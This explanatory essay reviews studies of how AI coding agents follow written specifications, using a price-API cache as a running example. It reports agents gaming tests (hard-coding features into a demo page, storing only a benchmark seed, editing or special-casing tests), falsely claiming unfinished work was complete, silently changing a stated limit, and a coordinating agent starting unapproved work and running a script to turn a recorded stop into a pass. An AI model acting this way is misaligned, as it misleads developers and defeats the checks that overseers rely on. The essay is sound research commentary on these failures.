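Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave GitHub's Copilot agent a working data table, a component for web pages, and told it to rebuild the table in another programming framework. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts that other developers could put into their own pages. They scored the result with 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A library displays nothing in a browser until a page uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page.

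The experiment had 18 runs, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests and built real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the tests. In the other 12 runs the agents could run the tests and see which failed, but couldn't read the test code. One of these agents never ran the tests and scored 161. The other 11 scored 221 or 222.

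The researchers looked at four functions that belonged in the library, including sorting and resizing columns. In seven of those 11 runs, the agent had written at least one of them directly into the demo page, and the library's own version was either missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent still described the reusable parts as finished in its final message.

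To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's resizing code with code that did nothing. In one of the seven runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run whose demo page actually used its library, the same change made 12 of them fail.

The developer in the price example never mentioned freshness, but these agents had a written instruction to build reusable parts. More than half of those that used the tests still didn't fully follow it, and no test checked whether anything used the library. This is a good reason to give every line of a specification its own test, even those that seem too obvious to need one.

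Crosley's rule is too strong, though. Claude kept its library in use in four of its six runs with the tests, although no test required it. They included all three in which the prompt warned that the tests were an aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 got the same warning and moved three of the four functions into the demo page in both runs where it used the tests. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz don't claim to know how common the behaviour is, because they have only 18 runs of one task.

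Crosley recommends keeping some acceptance tests hidden from the agent. That would expose an agent that fits its code to the tests it can see, but it wouldn't have helped here if the hidden tests had also used the demo page. A test that installed the library in an empty project would have helped. The equivalent for the price endpoint is to send test requests to the public address that customers use, so that the requests pass through every server and cache on the way.

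### The requirement gap and the model gap

The main objection is that no specification is complete. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, divide this problem into two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the developers assumed and those in which the program actually runs. A separate evaluation gap occurs when code breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions but still passes its checks. A proof can close the evaluation gap but not the other two.

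Their main example comes from the key-value stores that Liu and colleagues had agents build. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became six times faster. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only the 16-byte seed instead of the value. The store recomputed the value at every read, so every answer was still correct.

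Nobody had written that a store must keep whatever its users put in, which was a requirement gap. There was also a model gap, because real users' data doesn't follow a formula, and closing either gap would have left the other open.

In another case, an agent found that the keys in its test data were consecutive whole numbers, so it used each key directly as a position in memory. This was very fast but would have failed with most real data. Liu and colleagues count it as a hack, but add that it would be a legitimate optimisation if the traffic card in the specification listed such keys as a real property of the data.

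Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People can often judge a result without being able to state the rule behind their judgement, and they discover some of what they want only by using the program. A more detailed description of the world can still leave something out. They allow exceptions for narrow tasks. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one correct answer for each, so a specification of its arithmetic can be complete, though it would still leave out the circuit's speed and power use.

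The price specification has both kinds of gap. Suppose a customer opens a page that shows £10, the shop raises the price a minute later, and the customer pays £12 at the checkout. The API has still met all six lines of the specification, because they limit how old a price may be when the API sends it, but not how long it may then stay on a customer's screen.

As an example of a model gap, suppose the live shop reads prices from a second copy of the database that runs 3 seconds behind the main one, but the test system has only one database. In the live shop, the background refresh can then be 7.2 seconds behind a change. The tests will measure at most 4.2 seconds and pass.

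### What an incomplete specification is still good for

Krentsel and colleagues are probably right that nobody can certify such a specification as complete, but the six lines can be useful without being complete. The freshness limit rules out the one-hour TTL, under which 83% of answers were stale, even if nobody has thought about pages left open. With the 4-second refresh, about 0.4% are stale.

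Limits also give the agent a stopping point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, leaving out even one thing that people value can do unlimited harm, but only if the optimiser keeps optimising. An agent that has reached 100 milliseconds has no reason to give up something unstated to save another 3. This protection gets weaker as the limits get tighter. A p95 limit of 6 milliseconds would rule out the index and force the agent to use a cache.

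There is some evidence that partial checks find real faults. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java programs, including some that an established tool had missed. The conditions missed most of the bugs, so they can't replace other testing, but they need little human effort.

People can also add what they learn to a written specification. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, the specification set a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's store used all 8 GB before doing any work and ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The researchers added a field for spare memory to the specification, and the same agent's next store left about 15% free.

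Krentsel and colleagues recommend finding the remaining gaps by releasing a change to a small group of users first, monitoring it, and revising the specification when something goes wrong. The shop could compare one in every thousand of its API's answers with the database. The specification allows prices to be up to 5 seconds old, so when an answer doesn't match, the monitor also has to check when the price changed. If the refresh were reading from the delayed copy, the monitor would find an answer that breaks the limit about every 17 minutes at 1,000 requests a second. It has to use the main database for the comparison, because a monitor that used the delayed copy would also be 3 seconds behind and would report no violations.

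## What studies of written specifications have found

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether agents do better work with a more detailed specification by giving them the same programming tasks with more and less detail. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had to write a class in each of 51 tasks. A class is a unit of code that combines data with the functions that use it, called methods.

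### Removing detail step by step

Each task came in four versions. The most detailed version described every method, including its unusual cases and data structures, and gave example inputs and outputs. The second left out the examples. The third shortened the descriptions and no longer named the data structures, so that "add to the job_listings list" became "Publish positions". The last gave only each method's name and inputs.

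In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote about half the methods without seeing each other's work, and a program joined the halves. The table shows the average share of tests the finished classes passed.

| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions, no examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
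| Short descriptions, no data structures named | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Method names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Each reduction in the specification lowered the single agent's pass rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, so a few worked examples helped about as much as naming the data structures and unusual cases. Even with only names and inputs, the agent passed more than half of the tests, which shows how much it could guess from ordinary programming conventions. The pass rate of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell in almost the same way, from 87% to 55%.

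The results for two agents are harder to interpret. Chacón Sartori told one agent always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which look values up by a key. An agent working alone could see the constructor, the part of the class that sets up its data, but the two agents could not. When every agent could see it, the gap between one agent and two still averaged 15.7 points. Chacón Sartori takes this as evidence that the conflicting instructions don't cause the gap. But the two agents still had those instructions, so they could still be the cause.

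A further experiment tested the effect of adding the missing detail after the code had been written. Two agents wrote incompatible halves of each class from the method names alone, and a third agent merged them. The merged classes passed 52.7% of the tests when the third agent had only the method names, and 88.9% when it had the full specification. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves made no difference in the first case and lowered the pass rate to 82.3% in the second.

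Chacón Sartori concludes that restoring the specification is enough to repair the damage. However, both results are close to what a single agent achieved with the same information, so the merging agent may have largely rewritten the class rather than repaired it. Either way, the missing detail still helped after a failed first attempt, although the agents had to do some of the work twice.

### Which details help

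More detailed instructions don't always make agents more successful. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares detailed and concise instructions for agents that operate software through its screen. Across 1,859 matched pairs of runs, agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents with detailed instructions covered about 3 percentage points more of the steps on a reference path. But an agent can often reach the right result through different steps, so describing the steps matters mainly when the person cares how the agent does the task.

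Stating what the agent may change can have a larger effect. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and others with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. It never did so when the prompt ended with a passage listing what was authorised and what was out of scope. The line in the price specification that limits changes to one folder sets a similar boundary. The pilot used only one model, and Qu and others warn that such a test measures whether an agent follows a stated boundary, not whether it can work one out.

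Many projects also keep standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The evidence on these files is mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Gloaguen and others in which files written by developers slightly increased the share of issues that agents fixed, while files written by language models slightly reduced it. The files also raised costs by about 20%. The paper cites another study in which agents' runs were 28.6% shorter and used 16.6% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for) in projects with such a file.

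The contents of these files may matter more than having one. In a survey of 2,300 files that Voria and colleagues cite, 62.3% included commands for building and running the program, but only 14.5% mentioned performance requirements. An agent that reads a typical file would learn how to start the price API but not how fast it has to be.

### Specifications in everyday development

In spec-driven development, a developer or an agent writes a specification before an agent writes the code, often with a tool that supplies templates. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories.

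Most practitioners wrote specifications only for some tasks, mainly large new features. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the repositories described new features. Practitioners usually prompted the agent directly for small changes, bug fixes and urgent repairs. "Make the API faster" looks like a small change, so many of them would probably not have written a specification for it. A few decided whether to write one based on risk instead, which suits the price cache better because a ten-line change can show thousands of customers the wrong price.

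Most of the people who built the tools advised leaving implementation details out of a specification, but users often put them in. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications contained such details, based on a language model's judgments of a sample of 1,000. Users added them when a task was complex or when the agent lacked information, such as how an internal API worked. The experiment with classes gives some support for including these details, since naming the data structures was part of the detail that helped.

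But implementation details also go out of date sooner. If a developer renames the cache, "set PriceCache.ttl to 5" becomes outdated, but "Prices may be at most 5 seconds old" still applies. Three quarters of the specifications with implementation details named things like classes, functions, files or library versions. Agarwal and colleagues infer that these specifications go out of date faster, but they didn't measure whether the specifications still matched the code.

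Decay, in which a specification goes out of date, differs from drift, in which the agent departs from the specification while writing the code. Suppose the specification logs users out after 30 minutes. The agent drifts if it sets the limit to 60. The specification decays if the team later changes the limit to 60 in the code but forgets to update the specification. Comparing the specification with the code shows the same mismatch in both cases, so a person has to decide which one to correct.

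Practitioners described checking the code against the specification mainly when they completed a change. Some built their own checks to run later, but these were expensive, and they were unreliable when agents ran them. A specification can therefore match the code when the team accepts it and be wrong six months later without anyone noticing.

Agents may then follow the old text. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which the instruction file was out of date. Without a correcting instruction, the agents followed the file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. If the shop shortened its freshness limit from 60 seconds to 5 but left 60 in the file, the next agent to work on the cache might well change the limit back to 60.

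People may also miss errors in a new specification. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or left the review to another agent. Agents usually wrote the first draft, so an agent could choose a freshness limit, write it into the specification and build the cache to match without any person considering the number.

There is some evidence that projects with better specifications need fewer repairs. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications in 114 repositories for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Bug fixes made up a median of 11.8% of the commits (recorded changes) in the top third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the projects in the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third. Larger teams may write better specifications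 and also have fewer bugs for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that better specifications caused the lower share of bug fixes.

### A workflow that was supposed to stop

A specification can also include rules for how the agent works. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work they had done with a workflow they designed, which mostly ran on Claude Opus 5. A person had to approve each stage, and each task listed the files an agent could change. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared.

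The coordinating agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work in four. A file-synchronisation program caused three of those stops, and an agent working on a task caused the other. The agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their listed files, but the study didn't include a comparison without the rules, so it can't show that the rules were the reason.

The coordinating agent was less reliable. In one project, it asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them. The reply was to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which it took as permission to replace the figures. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the coordinating agent edited the tasks and started the work within two minutes. Abdo and Brom then ordered it to put the old figures back.

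The next check flagged that reversal as an undeclared change, and the coordinating agent recorded a stop. Seconds later, the agent ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the record of the stop survived, but the agent continued the work. The same agent ran the checks and judged the results, which is a good reason to have an ordinary program enforce a stop. Abdo and Brom cite another study in which some agents had limits only in their prompts, and one of them ran for 67 rounds when its limit was 30.

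### Do agents follow what is written?

Voria and colleagues tested how well agents follow standing instructions in real projects. They turned instructions into small programs that could check an agent's changes, and ran them on 6,541 commits from 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not. But they followed some consistently and others almost never, so a developer could learn little from an average rate about whether agents would follow a particular instruction. The method covers only instructions that leave evidence in the files, so it couldn't check, for example, whether an agent had thought about stale prices before adding a cache.

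A system can follow most individual instructions and still get few tasks fully correct. Abdo and Brom cite the ANCHOR benchmark, on which the best system met 70.1% of individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every scored item.

Written rules can also make an agent's work worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents worked with the same rules file. One added a requirement of its own, lost a third of its pass rate on hidden tests and still reported success. The other three lost less than 2.5 percentage points on the same projects. Testing a rules file with one agent is therefore not enough for a team that also uses others.

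### When the tests contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents specifications along with tests designed to conflict with them. For example, the specification might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. An agent can pass every test only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

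Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or that changed its output depending on how many times the test had called it. In the version with the clearest contradictions, two tests required different outputs for the same input.

On short programming problems, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often agents cheated. Under the loosest prompt, the agent was supposed to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Under the strictest, it was supposed to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not shape the code to pass such a test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%.

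The loosest prompt is an unfair test of honesty because it requires two things that can't both be done. But when Zhong and colleagues removed the words "and pass all tests", both models cheated more than 85% of the time, which suggests that the models treated passing the tests as a requirement anyway. The strictest prompt describes the exact problem the agent is about to meet. Its results show that a rule written for a conflict can work, but developers often don't foresee the conflict.

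Strict wording helped much less on larger tasks from real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of these tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one. Giving agents an option to stop worked better. When Zhong and colleagues let them submit a phrase that ended the run and flagged the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

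These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the results still suggest a way to improve the price specification. The specification tells the agent to stop and ask if no design meets every line. Giving the agent a specific way to do this, such as submitting a message that ends the run, may work better than the instruction alone.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only kept them useful and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

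### A lower limit moved from 7 to 8

An agent may also change a stated number without mentioning it. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex nearly identical written specifications for a signal detection test. Each agent had to add 100 simulated signals from merging black holes to simulated detector noise and then try to find them. A signal counted as found if its strength relative to the noise was above 8.

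The instructions for the second run specified signals with strengths from 7 to 50. Codex used that range and found 99 of the 100, missing one that measured 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 without reporting it and found all 100. If the strengths were spread evenly, only about two signals in a hundred would fall between 7 and 8, but those signals show what happens just below the detection threshold. Removing them made the test less useful, even though the result looked better.

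Inguglia treats the change as one interpretation of an ambiguous instruction rather than an error, because the instruction didn't explain how to handle signals below the threshold. That is generous, since the number 7 was clear, and an agent that thought the number was a mistake could have reported it. The equivalent for the price endpoint would be an agent changing the freshness limit from 5 seconds to 19, so that a simple cache meets the speed limit, without telling the developer.

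However, the agents sometimes had to depart from the specification. For the first run, it included a command option that didn't exist and gave the wrong numbers for the data files. Claude Code corrected these faults without reporting them and finished in 3.4 minutes. Codex reported each problem and restarted the affected step, which contributed to its longer time of 15.9 minutes. Both agents were right to make the corrections, but only Codex left a clear record of them. Forbidding all departures would have made the task impossible, but requiring agents to report each one would have covered both the wrong file numbers and the changed limit.

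Both agents also missed the specification's target of fewer than 1,000 templates, which are the model signals that the program compares with the data. The specification's other settings led to about 3,400. Both agents completed the remaining steps. The study covered only one pipeline and two runs, so it can't show which agent follows instructions better in general.

### Write first, or correct as you go

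Some developers argue that capable agents have made detailed specifications unnecessary. They would state the goal loosely and correct what the agent produces. Eisele rejects this view in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, but there is a good case for it.

Some practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. Writing a specification first also costs time and money. One team on Reddit reported that runs with a specification used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as direct prompting, and that it couldn't prove the code was any better. The merging experiment also supports correcting later, since providing the full specification still helped after a failed attempt.

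*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the best case for writing the specification first. Monperrus gave Claude Code a 926-word description of a coding agent and asked for a program that met it. The resulting agent, given the same description, built another working agent. He argues that developers should therefore maintain and review the specification rather than the code, because they can always generate the code again. However, he tested this on one small program and checked the results by hand. Models have probably been trained on many descriptions of coding agents, so they could fill gaps in this specification that they couldn't fill in one for an unusual business system.

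Eisele argues that a loose request only postpones the work, because a person has to judge every result, while an automatic test can repeat the same check with little effort. He describes total cost as a U-shaped curve that is lowest at a moderate level of detail, around well-structured acceptance criteria. An essay published by O'Reilly makes a similar argument and warns that too much text can confuse an agent, especially if old plans remain beside current requirements. Neither essay reports measurements, so the curve is an opinion.

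Whether it is better to write a specification first or correct the work afterwards depends partly on whether errors are visible. Suppose the six-line price specification costs £30 in developer time to write and check, and each round of corrections costs £5. If the task is a change to the page layout, the developer can see what is wrong and might fix it in three rounds for £15, half the cost of a specification of similar length.

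A stale price gives the developer no such signal. In the earlier example, a wrong guess with a 60-second TTL cost the shop £480 over ten days. A specification that would prevent that loss is worth writing if the chance of a wrong guess is above about 6%. Asking one question would cost even less, but the agent can only ask if it notices that something is missing.

What the agent reports also affects what people can correct. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated supervisors read an agent's report and gave further instructions. They changed their instructions 18.9 percentage points more often when they saw a fact the report had omitted than when they were reminded of something they already knew. The agents had already solved many of the tasks by then, so the experiment shows little about whether the new instructions improved the results.

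Correcting as you go also works only if somebody can easily undo the mistake. A bad page layout takes minutes to replace, but a database can't be restored after an agent deletes the only copy. This is an inference from the two examples, as none of these studies measured how much to specify depending on how hard a mistake is to undo.

People also commonly argue for writing more when many agents work on a task. Eisele argues that one agent's misunderstanding grows as others build on it. The experiment with classes supports this only in part. Two agents did worse than one at every level of detail, and were 30 percentage points behind even with the fullest descriptions. But both conditions lost about 33 points between the fullest descriptions and the barest, so detail added about as many points with one agent as with two. A simpler reason to write more is that many agents can share the same requirements.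 If ten agents use the £30 price specification, it costs £3 for each, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. For exploratory work, the O'Reilly essay recommends specifying boundaries, such as what must remain true and which decisions need a person, instead of outcomes. The developer could let the agent try any design for the price endpoint as long as no price is more than 5 seconds old. This is also a practitioner's advice, although the pilot by Qu and others gives some support for short boundaries.
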